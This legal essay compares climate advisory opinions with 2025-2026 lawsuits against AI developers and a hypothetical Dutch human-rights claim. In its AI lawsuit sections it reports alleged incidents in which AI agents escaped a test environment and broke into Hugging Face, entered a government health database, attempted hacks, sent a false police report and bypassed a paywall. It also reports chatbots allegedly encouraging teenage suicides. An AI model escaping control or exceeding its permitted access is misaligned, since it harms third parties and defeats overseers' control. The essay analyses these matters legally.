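Two proceedings about nuclear weapons show how much difference the procedure makes. In 1996 the same court answered a question from the General Assembly about whether threatening or using such weapons could be lawful. Ten years later the UN Human Rights Committee declined to consider a complaint from more than 2,000 Dutch people about their government's position on nuclear weapons, because none of them was a victim.

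The disadvantage of an advisory opinion is that nobody can use the proceedings to win a ruling against a country. The judges declined to say whether any particular country had broken the law, and left that to future cases.

The judges heard ten days of argument in December 2024. Two speakers came from the students' organisation, Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change. Wewerinke-Singh, the scholar who criticised parts of the *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment, spoke for Vanuatu. The court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025.

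### Duties that begin before the harm

The International Court of Justice rejected some governments' argument that only the climate treaties applied because states had negotiated them as a careful compromise. It also relied on human rights law, the law of the sea, and treaties on the ozone layer, biodiversity and desertification. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had already advised that many provisions of the UN sea convention oblige states to act on climate change.

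The court also relied on customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. Custom requires every state to prevent significant harm to the environment, and the court held that this includes the climate system. A state therefore cannot escape this duty by leaving a treaty. The duty still applies to the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. The court added that a state outside the climate treaties must show that its policies meet the duty.

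The standard is due diligence, which concerns effort and not results. A state is not at fault merely because the world keeps warming, but it is at fault if it fails to take the measures within its power. The judges called the standard stringent. Among other things, a government has to:

- adopt and enforce rules that can achieve deep, rapid and sustained emission cuts, including by private companies;
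- look for the relevant science and act on it;
- assess the climate effects of particularly significant projects;
- notify and consult other states where this is needed to prevent harm.

Rich countries have to do more than poor ones. The wrongful act is the failure to take appropriate action, not the emission itself. Granting licences to explore for fossil fuels or subsidising fossil fuels can count as such a failure.

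The duty applies before any harm has occurred, as long as there is a risk of significant harm. The more probable and serious the harm, the more care a state must take. A state may not delay prevention because the science is uncertain. Uncertainty of this kind had defeated the claimants in the complaint about French nuclear tests. That outcome is compatible with the duty, because a state can have a duty to guard against a danger before anyone can prove that the danger threatens them personally. But that duty can go unenforced if every court with jurisdiction over the state requires a victim.

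Relying on the IPCC, some of whose authors had met them before the hearings, the judges regarded the risk to the climate as "indisputably established". They therefore did not have to apply these principles to a disputed danger. Their remarks on precaution would support a claim about a less certain catastrophe, but they did not decide how much evidence such a claim would need.

### What the court gave future generations

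Many governments invoked intergenerational equity, the idea that people alive today hold the planet in trust for those who come later. The judges accepted it as a guide to interpreting other rules but held that it cannot replace those rules or go beyond their limits.

Suppose a government is choosing between two plans that both reach net zero in 2050. One cuts emissions steadily, while the other makes most of its cuts in the 2040s. The government has to consider how the delay would affect people who are now children or not yet born. If it ignores them, a court may find that it has not carried out its treaty duties properly. But the principle of intergenerational equity does not create a separate duty that somebody could enforce on behalf of the unborn.

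This is close to the German constitutional court's decision in *Neubauer* that the state had to protect future generations but nobody could bring a complaint on their behalf. The General Assembly asked about future generations in both its questions, and the International Court of Justice wrote much more about how governments should take them into account than about what they could claim.

### States that can sue without an injury

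The court was much more generous about which states may bring a case. It held that duties to protect the climate are obligations erga omnes, so each state owes them to all the others. Even a state that has suffered no harm can complain of a breach of the customary duties, and if it is party to a climate treaty, it can also complain of a breach of the treaty's main duties to cut emissions.

The judges cited as precedent a case in which The Gambia was allowed to sue Myanmar for genocide against the Rohingya, although the alleged crimes had not injured The Gambia.

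Suppose a large emitter abandons its climate policy, and worsening storms damage a Pacific island. Luxembourg could ask a court to order the emitter to stop breaking its obligations and to promise not to do so again. It could also ask the court to make the emitter compensate the island, but could not claim money for itself.

Between states, then, international law allows something like the actio popularis that the Strasbourg Court forbids to individuals. The usual practical objection, which worried the Strasbourg judges, is that such claims would bring a flood of applications. That is unlikely between states, because there are fewer than 200 of them and governments have diplomatic reasons not to sue each other.

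The International Court of Justice also considered states that may lose their territory to the sea, and advised that a state does not necessarily cease to exist when one of its constituent elements disappears. A country whose islands had become uninhabitable might therefore still be able to bring a claim for what it had lost.

### Compensation and the injured party

A claimant who wants money has to identify who was harmed, because reparation requires damage to a particular state or, under human rights law, to particular people. A court can order a state to stop breaching its obligations even if the breach has caused no damage. The Hague Court of Appeal had made a similar distinction between orders and damages in *Urgenda*.

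Some governments told the International Court of Justice that nobody could prove who had caused climate damage. Others wanted it to presume causation. It rejected both arguments and kept its usual test, a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. In a climate case this involves two steps:

1. The claimant shows that climate change caused or worsened the event. Scientists can often establish this for heatwaves, floods and droughts.
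2. The claimant shows how far a particular state, or group of states, is responsible for the damage. A court has to decide this on the facts of each case.

An injured state can sue one emitter without suing the rest. The judges thought it scientifically possible to work out each country's total contribution to global emissions, but they did not say how to turn that into a sum of money. One possible method starts with a storm that does $500 million of damage. Scientists attribute 30% of the damage to climate change, the defendant has produced 5% of the world's emissions, and 40% of those emissions resulted from its failure to take proper care. Its bill would be

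$500 million × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.40 = $3 million.

Each of these percentages could be disputed. The last would probably be the hardest to establish because emissions are not unlawful in themselves, so a court would have to estimate how much a careful government would have allowed.

A court would also have to decide when the duty began. According to the IPCC figures in the opinion, about 58% of human greenhouse gas emissions from the start of industrialisation to 2019 occurred before 1990. If states had no duty to limit emissions until governments understood the danger, much of the historical total might not count. The judges left this question to later cases.

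The court made some concessions to claimants. Where the extent of the damage is uncertain, a court may in exceptional cases award a lump sum based on the range that the evidence supports. Reparation can also include rebuilding roads or restoring ecosystems. Rich countries had agreed to the Paris Agreement's article on loss and damage on the understanding that it created no basis for liability. The court held that this understanding did not exclude liability under the general rules.

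### What individuals got

The second question to the International Court of Justice expressly mentioned individuals, but the court's answer about them was short. It said that whether a person can hold a state responsible depends on the particular treaties and other legal instruments that apply between them, and it did not create a general right to sue.

The tests therefore stayed the same for most of the claimants in the climate cases. Müllner, the Austrian with multiple sclerosis, still has to qualify as a victim in Strasbourg, and a young American still needs standing under Article III. The opinions did give them a stronger argument on the merits once a court agrees to hear them. The judges advised that states must protect the climate in order to guarantee human rights, and that people cannot fully enjoy other rights without a clean, healthy and sustainable environment.

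They were more specific about people who flee. A state may not send someone back to a country where climate change creates a real risk of irreparable harm to their right to life. This rule protects an identifiable person from a danger close at hand, so it avoids the usual difficulties about victims.

The court also left open when a state owes human rights duties to people outside its territory. The European Court of Human Rights had taken a narrow view in *Duarte Agostinho*, while the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child had taken a broad one in *Sacchi*.

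### The Inter-American Court's broader answer

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took the broad view. Chile and Colombia had asked for its advice in January 2023. The court's press release (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025) reports more than 260 written submissions from over 600 participants, the most in its history. The court adopted Advisory Opinion 32/25 on 29 May 2025 and published it on 3 July, three weeks before the International Court of Justice's opinion.

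The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' official summary, *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), repeats a rule from the court's earlier cases. If pollution from one country violates the rights of people in another, those people come under the polluting country's jurisdiction, but they must show a causal link between what happened there and the violation. Under this rule, the six young Portuguese would not have lost against the other 32 states merely because they lived abroad, but they would have had to trace their injuries to each of those states.

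The two courts also treated access to justice differently. The International Court of Justice let a person's right to sue depend on what treaties and laws provide. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights made access to justice part of what states owe people in the climate emergency. It requires "enhanced due diligence", a standard that Celorio (2025) describes as historic in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*. States must assess risks thoroughly, take ambitious preventive measures and strictly respect people's rights to information, participation and access to justice. A government with a good emissions target could therefore fall short if its people had no way to challenge its climate policy in court.

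The Inter-American Court also had a better legal basis for collective claims. It recognised a right to a healthy climate, derived from the right to a healthy environment. The latter belongs to individuals but also has a collective side, which the court described as a universal value owed to present and future generations. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Advisory Opinion AO-32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025) points out that the court had included future generations in an earlier opinion, AO-23/17.

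If a whole community holds a right, a judge can hardly reject a claim because everyone in the community shares the injury. KlimaSeniorinnen had no such right to rely on at the European Court of Human Rights, and the judges had to devise a special rule to let it sue. Even with a collective right, a court would still need some test of whether an organisation represents the community it claims to act for.

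The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took two positions that do not require harm to a person. It endorsed recognising nature as a holder of rights, as Colombia's Supreme Court had done for the Amazon. It also held that causing massive and irreversible environmental damage breaks a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. The argument for this prohibition is that all other rights depend on a habitable planet, which is very similar to Judge Staton's reasoning in *Juliana*. The conclusions of the International Court of Justice include no such prohibition.

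Verfassungsblog describes the opinion as a decisive shift, because the link between human rights and the environment had long been largely aspirational. A writer in Pressenza, a news agency, strongly doubts that states can carry it out, because it lacks practical detail and states differ so much in their means. That doubt is plausible for a duty as demanding as preventing the worst climate scenarios, but less convincing for access to justice, since a legislature can change the rules on standing at little expense.

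### Reception up to December 2026

Vanuatu returned to the General Assembly with a draft resolution on the International Court of Justice's opinion that demanded full compensation for climate damage, according to the Pacific Islands News Association report *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation* (2026). After debating several proposed amendments, the Assembly adopted a resolution on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against it (allAfrica, 2026). Three years earlier, the Assembly had agreed to request the court's opinion without a vote.

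Pacific governments have since used the opinion in climate negotiations. PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026) reports that Vanuatu said in November that the opinion must guide that year's UN climate conference. The Strasbourg Court had already drawn on the opinion in *Greenpeace Nordic*, and the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* predicts that the Assembly's resolution will become a touchstone for future climate litigation.

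Sceptics can point out that the opinion binds nobody and that some of the largest producers of oil and gas voted against the resolution. The judges themselves wrote that international law has an "important but ultimately limited role" in solving the problem. But the treaties and customary rules they interpreted are binding, and Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025), in *ICJ*, stress that the opinion rests largely on existing law. If a government ignores the opinion, a national or regional court may apply the same interpretation in a judgment that the government has to obey.

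That reply works only where some court has power over the government. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between two states only if both have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and neither China nor Russia accepts the court's general jurisdiction today. The UN climate convention allows states to take disputes there, but only if both sides have opted in. The ruling on obligations erga omnes greatly increased the number of possible claimants, but it did not change which states can be sued. Britain, Germany and Japan have accepted the court's general jurisdiction, with exceptions, so an island state that wants a binding judgment might have to sue one of them first, even if other countries emit far more.

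## Lawsuits to stop or restrain AI development, 2025 to 2026

Only governments and international bodies can ask for an advisory opinion, so people who fear a disaster from artificial intelligence have gone to American courts. In 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a researcher living in Hawaii, asked a federal judge to keep ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures it had once promised or recommended, such as spending 20% of its computing resources on safety research. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt wrote that he had first tried to get the state legislature to pass AI laws, and that he wanted a pause, not a permanent ban.

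Hunt represented himself and relied on product liability law and public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public, such as the use of a road or river. According to MLex (2025), OpenAI answered that he had not alleged a sufficient injury, that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, and that he was asking the court to decide policy questions. MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025) reports that Hunt cited Hawaii's 2024 settlement with young climate claimants in reply. The settlement was weak support because it shows only what a state agency was willing to accept and does not bind a private company.

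The judge dismissed the case for lack of standing on 17 September 2025. Hunt had argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake, according to Midpage's summary of the order, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). That expertise doesn't explain why an accident would hurt him more than his neighbours, though it may explain why he worried more. He also described threats to Hawaii's economy, culture and safety, which everybody there would share. The judge let him rewrite most of his claims. After Hunt did so and again asked for an order against OpenAI, the judge told the company to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

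By suing in a federal court, Hunt had chosen the stricter standing test. Most of the later claimants went to state courts.

### Families with a death to prove

Megan Garcia could easily show an injury because her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. That autumn she sued the company, its two founders and Google. The advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law represented her, and its *Ensuring AI Safety* calls hers the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company. She alleged that the product was defective and its makers negligent, and she sought damages and protection for other children.

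The defendants asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. The judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage. In 2025 she let several claims go ahead, including strict liability and negligence, as National Law Review notes. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

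In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Besides damages, they asked for age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help.

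Many similar suits have followed. Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four on 14 October, after a dozen earlier ones (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California's courts are handling many of these suits together.

Causation is hard for the families to prove, because a company can argue that a teenager was already ill or got round the safeguards. The orders they want would also do little to prevent a larger catastrophe, since OpenAI could check every user's age and still build a much more powerful model the following year.

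Users of AI products fare worse when they sue over something that might happen. Inside Class Actions describes a federal case about Gemini, Google's AI assistant, in which the claimants listed personal data that the software "could have" accessed but none that it had. The court found no injury and added that the claimants could remove any future risk by switching the feature off. The Strasbourg judges had similarly expected climate applicants to take reasonable personal steps to adapt. Claimants cannot switch off a dangerous system running in a company's own data centre, so this part of the reasoning should not apply to catastrophic risk.

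### Why an attorney general needs no injury

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and, in most states, an elected politician. When she sues to enforce the state's laws, she has to prove that the defendant broke one, but she generally does not have to show that she was harmed, just as a prosecutor does not have to be the victim of the crime. The legislature has authorized her to enforce those laws, and the state has its own interest in making people obey them.

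The states that have sued OpenAI are enforcing their own consumer laws in their own courts. Massachusetts could not do this in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, because it was challenging a federal agency under a federal statute.

Scalia argued that a neglected majority should protect itself through politics. That argument is weaker when an official the majority elected brings the suit, because the suit is one way to do that, although the judge still decides how far the order may go.

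Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) ranks the lawsuit among the most significant enforcement actions that a state attorney has brought against an AI company. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted, and that OpenAI misrepresented it as safe. Uthmeier is suing under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and for public nuisance, and he wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. He disclaimed any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case into a federal court.

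In September Florida widened its case beyond the chatbot and asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and wanted policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". The pause gives the judge less reason to act urgently. But OpenAI can resume training at any time, and American courts are usually reluctant to treat a dispute as over because the defendant has voluntarily changed its behaviour.

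Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their complaints are separate but share lawyers and long passages of text. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal.

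The eight states also cite a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. It is the most serious known incident of its kind. Iowa has brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests such agents.

The eight states may struggle to connect the violations they allege with the order they want. They seek financial penalties, but Claims Journal reports that they also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values. If a judge finds that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, she can order the company to correct its advertising and pay a penalty. A ban on developing self-improving AI would go far beyond that violation and would need evidence about the research itself. Public nuisance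 and Iowa's claim about testing fit such a ban better, because both concern dangerous conduct as well as misleading statements.

### Four nonprofits against five developers

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a state court in San Francisco. They are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want an injunction that would do two things:

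1. The companies could not develop or deploy any AI system more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint.
2. They could not let AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
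- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* starts with incidents that the nonprofits say have already happened. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, they describe AI agents that gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, tried to hack a university's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got round a paywall protecting vote data in Georgia. They argue that this is "just the beginning", because the companies are building more powerful systems that they neither understand nor control.

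To argue that AI could cause a catastrophe, the nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

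Such statements make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary. Urgenda benefited similarly when the Dutch government accepted the main findings of climate science, but those findings included a detailed account of how emissions cause harm and roughly when. Amodei gave no date with his 25% estimate and did not say who would be hurt or how. The nonprofits also quote a 2015 remark by Altman that AI will probably lead to the end of the world. Hunt quoted the same remark and conceded that Altman was probably joking.

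The evidence of past incidents is much better, but it supports the order less directly. If agents escaped during a security test, a judge might forbid such tests unless the company isolates its computers from the internet and lets outsiders check. She would need further reasons to stop five companies from improving their models at all. The nonprofits answer that each new model will be harder to contain than the last, so companies that cannot control today's systems should not build stronger ones. That is a sensible inference but still a prediction, and the judge would have to decide how sure of it she needs to be.

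Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. No court had ruled on it by 13 November.

### A risk that costs an organisation money

The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. A practice counts as unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, so a claimant can use the statute to enforce laws she could not otherwise sue under. Judges may also stop a company that "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so a claimant does not always have to wait for the violation. A private claimant can win an injunction and recover money the defendant took from her, but not damages.

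Until 2004 anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the general public without having lost anything, so California had something close to an actio popularis in commercial cases. Some lawyers abused it by threatening thousands of small businesses over trivial violations and collecting settlements. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private claimant to have suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The attorney general and certain other public lawyers are exempt from this requirement.

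A small loss is enough, but an advocacy group does not normally buy anything from the companies it criticises. It can instead rely on *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). An insurer had pressured doctors who referred patients outside its network, and the doctors' association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising members about it. California's Supreme Court held that this could count as lost money or property, because the association pays its staff and could have used their time for something else. The association had to have spent the time responding to a threat to its mission, and time spent on the lawsuit or preparing it did not count.

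According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Swenson's (2026) report for the Associated Press, the nonprofits claim they suffered losses by diverting resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that advanced AI threatens. Irreplaceable Education Fund, for instance, says it shifted resources to AI risks.

The companies may argue that The Alliance for Secure AI has lost nothing by working on AI risk, because that is what it exists to do, but this would not settle the matter. The doctors' association was also doing its usual kind of work when it advised members about an insurer, and it succeeded because it could identify the policy and count the hours it spent. The nonprofits will need similar records linking their spending to particular practices of each defendant. This should be easier for hacking by AI agents than for research into superintelligence, because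 an organisation can show what it did after a known hacking incident.

Under federal law the same claim would probably fail. In *Clapper*, the US Supreme Court held that people cannot create an injury by spending money to avoid a harm they fear. In *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, decided a year after *Aetna*, it held that medical associations opposed to an abortion drug could not gain standing through their own spending. The companies may try to use these cases even in California, because Proposition 64 borrowed the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law and expressly mentioned the federal requirements. But a trial judge in San Francisco has to follow *Aetna* unless the California Supreme Court overrules it.

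If the argument succeeds, the injury that gives the nonprofits standing will be the loss of a few hundred hours of staff time, while the order they want concerns the survival of humanity. The neighbours in *Duke Power* similarly relied on the warming of lakes to challenge a law about nuclear accidents. The connection is closer in the AI case, since the nonprofits say they spent the time because of the danger they want to stop. But they would not have to show that anyone had suffered physical harm or that any member was in greater danger than anyone else.

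### Defences the companies can raise

Plaintiffs with standing would still have to show that the feared harm is likely enough to justify an injunction. The companies can repeat OpenAI's answer to Hunt that nuisance law does not cover potential harm from lawful products. American courts disagree about how far nuisance law reaches such products. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply public nuisance to a drug company's marketing of opioids, because it did not want to extend nuisance law to lawful products.

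The California lead paint precedent helps the nonprofits only partly, because the paint was already on the walls of houses where children lived and the remedy was to remove it. Courts can also forbid a nuisance before it begins, but they usually require proof that serious harm is highly probable. A 25% chance of disaster, though intolerable in an aircraft, might not meet that standard.

Public nuisance claims raise a second standing problem. In California, a private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to her, which resembles the requirement that an injury be distinct from other people's. The nonprofits may be able to avoid this by treating the nuisance as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law, where they would have to show only that they lost money.

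Separation of powers is likely to be a more serious obstacle. OpenAI told the Hawaii court that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. California judges, too, can decline an unfair competition claim that would involve them in complex economic policy, as a freeze on five of the country's most important companies would. The freeze would also leave foreign and smaller developers free to catch up, which raises the same doubts about redressability as in *Juliana*.

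The nonprofits have asked for a simple prohibition, so no judge would have to write a national AI plan. But the prohibition would be hard to enforce because there is no agreed measure of which systems are "more capable". Suppose a company releases a model that is 10% better than its predecessor at writing software, equally good at mathematics and 5% worse at biology. Whether the model violates the order would depend on how the judge weighs these abilities, and the companies would argue about it every few months. The Dutch courts avoided this problem in *Urgenda* because a country's emissions can be measured as a single number. A ban on a specific practice, such as letting AI agents run experiments without human approval, would be easier to check than a general limit on capability.

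The companies may also argue that federal law displaces state law. Power companies won a climate case with a similar argument in 2011, in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut*. The US Supreme Court held that several states could not use the federal courts' own law of nuisance to cap emissions, because Congress had given that task to the EPA. Congress has not given any agency a comparable power over advanced AI, so the argument is weaker for now, but it could become much stronger if the new Congress passes an AI law. Swenson notes that the Democrats, who won control of Congress in the November elections, have stressed the need for regulation.

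Lawyers have been sceptical about suing before a disaster. Their answer in the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* is "Not So Fast". In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentary on the complaint, Hetzscholdt (2026) thinks that the nonprofits have good evidence of safety and control problems but a much harder case for the injunction they want. He objects that they treat an incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them. Nobody can perfectly predict how aircraft or medicines will behave either, but people use both because someone manages the risks.

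The comparison with aircraft and medicines is fair about how well people understand the technology, but less helpful about how it is controlled. An aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator before its planes carry passengers, and a drug company has to run trials before it sells a medicine. If AI developers faced a similar check, the nonprofits would have much less reason to ask for a freeze.

### Subscribers who say that AI is too slow

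By contrast, claimants in an antitrust suit reported on 21 September 2026 allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that this may have harmed paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer. If such an agreement injures someone's "business or property", federal law lets her sue for three times her loss. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a service that would have been worth $2 a month more to her if the companies had kept competing. Over a year she has lost $24 and could claim $72. A million subscribers like her could claim $72 million.

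The subscriber's injury is tiny, but she is a present victim in the ordinary sense because she can be identified, has proof of purchase, and has already suffered the loss. She would still have to prove that the companies made an agreement and that better products would otherwise have reached her. Judges are used to estimating from prices and past releases what a market would have looked like without a cartel, but no comparable records exist for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

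The rules on standing therefore make it easier to sue AI companies for slowing down together than for failing to slow down. Some of their chief executives have said they favour slower development, so that safety measures can catch up. If their companies agreed to slow down together, they could be exposed to damages, even if caution was their only motive. Paying for outside safety checks carries less risk, because it does not by itself limit what a company sells. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to support such checks in a White House accord on 29 September. EconoTimes describes the accord as having no mandatory timeline or sanctions. A court-ordered freeze would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, since the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

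## Whether a human rights claim about AI catastrophe could be heard

The lawsuits against AI developers rely on consumer, nuisance and product liability law. A human rights claim would instead accuse a government of failing to protect people from AI. Some legal scholars think states already have a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have filed a human rights claim about one.

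### The duty that scholars describe

The most detailed argument comes from Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They reason as follows:

1. Human rights treaties bind states and not companies, but a state's positive obligation to protect life covers dangers that companies create.
2. The danger does not have to come from a person. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to natural disasters, so it should also cover an AI system that nobody controls.
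3. The danger does not have to be certain, because the precautionary principle applies to any threat of grave and irreversible harm.
4. The state must therefore assess the risk and pass laws on the licensing, operation and supervision of the technology.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) similarly argues that states must protect people from AI as individuals, as communities and as a species.

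The first two steps are fairly well supported. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, a guide to how these treaties apply to AI, accepts that the duty can cover threats from private companies and may require a state to assess and reduce the risks.

The third step is weaker. The UN Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in its 2019 guidance on the right to life, but only for environmental dangers. The Strasbourg cases that Druzin and colleagues cite include one heard after an explosion at a rubbish tip and another heard after a flood from a reservoir. These cases show that a state can be liable for ignoring a danger, but they are much weaker support for a right to complain before the disaster. *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* argues that the Strasbourg court cannot adopt a strong precautionary principle without departing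 from its own environmental judgments.

Druzin and colleagues also describe a weaker version of the principle, which allows a government to restrict a risky product but does not oblige it to. This version could help a government defend its AI regulations against a trade complaint, but it would not help someone suing a government that had done nothing.

### A Dutch foundation takes its government to court

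Suppose a Dutch foundation with 5,000 supporters sues the state in The Hague. It asks the court to order the state to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, by requiring developers to obtain a licence and pass external safety tests.

The foundation would have a reasonable chance of being heard. The rule that let Urgenda sue requires no victim, and a catastrophe would threaten all residents in much the same way. Under the stricter rules in force since 2020, the foundation's main difficulty would probably be showing that it is sufficiently representative.

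If an association lost in the Dutch courts and went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, standing would be a much bigger obstacle. The Court created its generous standing rule for associations in climate cases partly because of features it thought made climate change special. Some of its reasons apply equally to AI, since the harm could be irreversible and those most affected may have little political influence. But the Court also drew on a treaty about access to justice in environmental matters, and there is no comparable treaty for AI. The Dutch Supreme Court could ask Strasbourg for an advisory opinion on whether the rule extends beyond climate cases before deciding the case.

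Without that extension, one of the supporters would have to qualify as a victim. According to *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation*, the older environmental cases require harm that is severe, worse than what other people face, specific to the applicant and close in time. Human extinction is severe enough, but it would be no worse for the applicant than for anyone else, and nobody can say when it might happen.

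The foundation would also have to show a "real and immediate risk" to life. The dispute in *Urgenda* was about "immediate", which the Dutch Supreme Court read broadly. In an AI case the two sides would probably argue about whether the risk is real, because the government is unlikely to accept the foundation's account of the danger.

### Evidence for the climate and for AI

Urgenda could cite the IPCC, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in January 2025. About 30 countries backed it, but its writers controlled the content, so a government can more easily disown its findings. The first edition also recorded that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI while others thought it likely, and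 lawyers for the state would quote that passage.

Surveys show widespread concern. Druzin and colleagues cite one from 2022 in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned of an "existential risk to humanity" and called for independent checks and agreed limits (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*). These statements help to show that a government knew about the concern, but they do not explain how the catastrophe would happen in the way that climate science explains how emissions cause warming.

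Treaty law on climate and AI differs just as much. The Paris Agreement sets a temperature goal, from which scientists can calculate a carbon budget. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention requires states to assess risks and to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but it sets no limit on how capable or dangerous a system may be. Stoyanova (2025) studied the negotiating documents and found that governments weakened the convention's protections during the talks.

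KlimaSeniorinnen could also rely on recorded deaths from heat. The foundation could point to the suicides that families attribute to chatbots, and to the AI agents that escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. The break-in is more relevant because it involved a loss of control. The foundation would still have to explain how such failures could lead to mass death, which experts disagree about.

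### What the Dutch state could change

Most leading AI developers are American, and others are Chinese. The Dutch government has some influence because it controls exports of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. But the EU's AI Act harmonises the rules on AI and makes the European Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models, so the government could argue that it no longer has the power to set up its own licensing system.

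The Dutch courts' answer to the "drop in the ocean" argument would not work well for AI. Every cut in emissions helps a little, but a Dutch rule on AI could make a developer move abroad or help a less careful rival overtake it, so the danger might stay the same or increase. Limits on chip-making machines are more promising, since they could slow many developers at once. Under the test in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the foundation would have to show that the measure it wants has a real prospect of reducing the harm.

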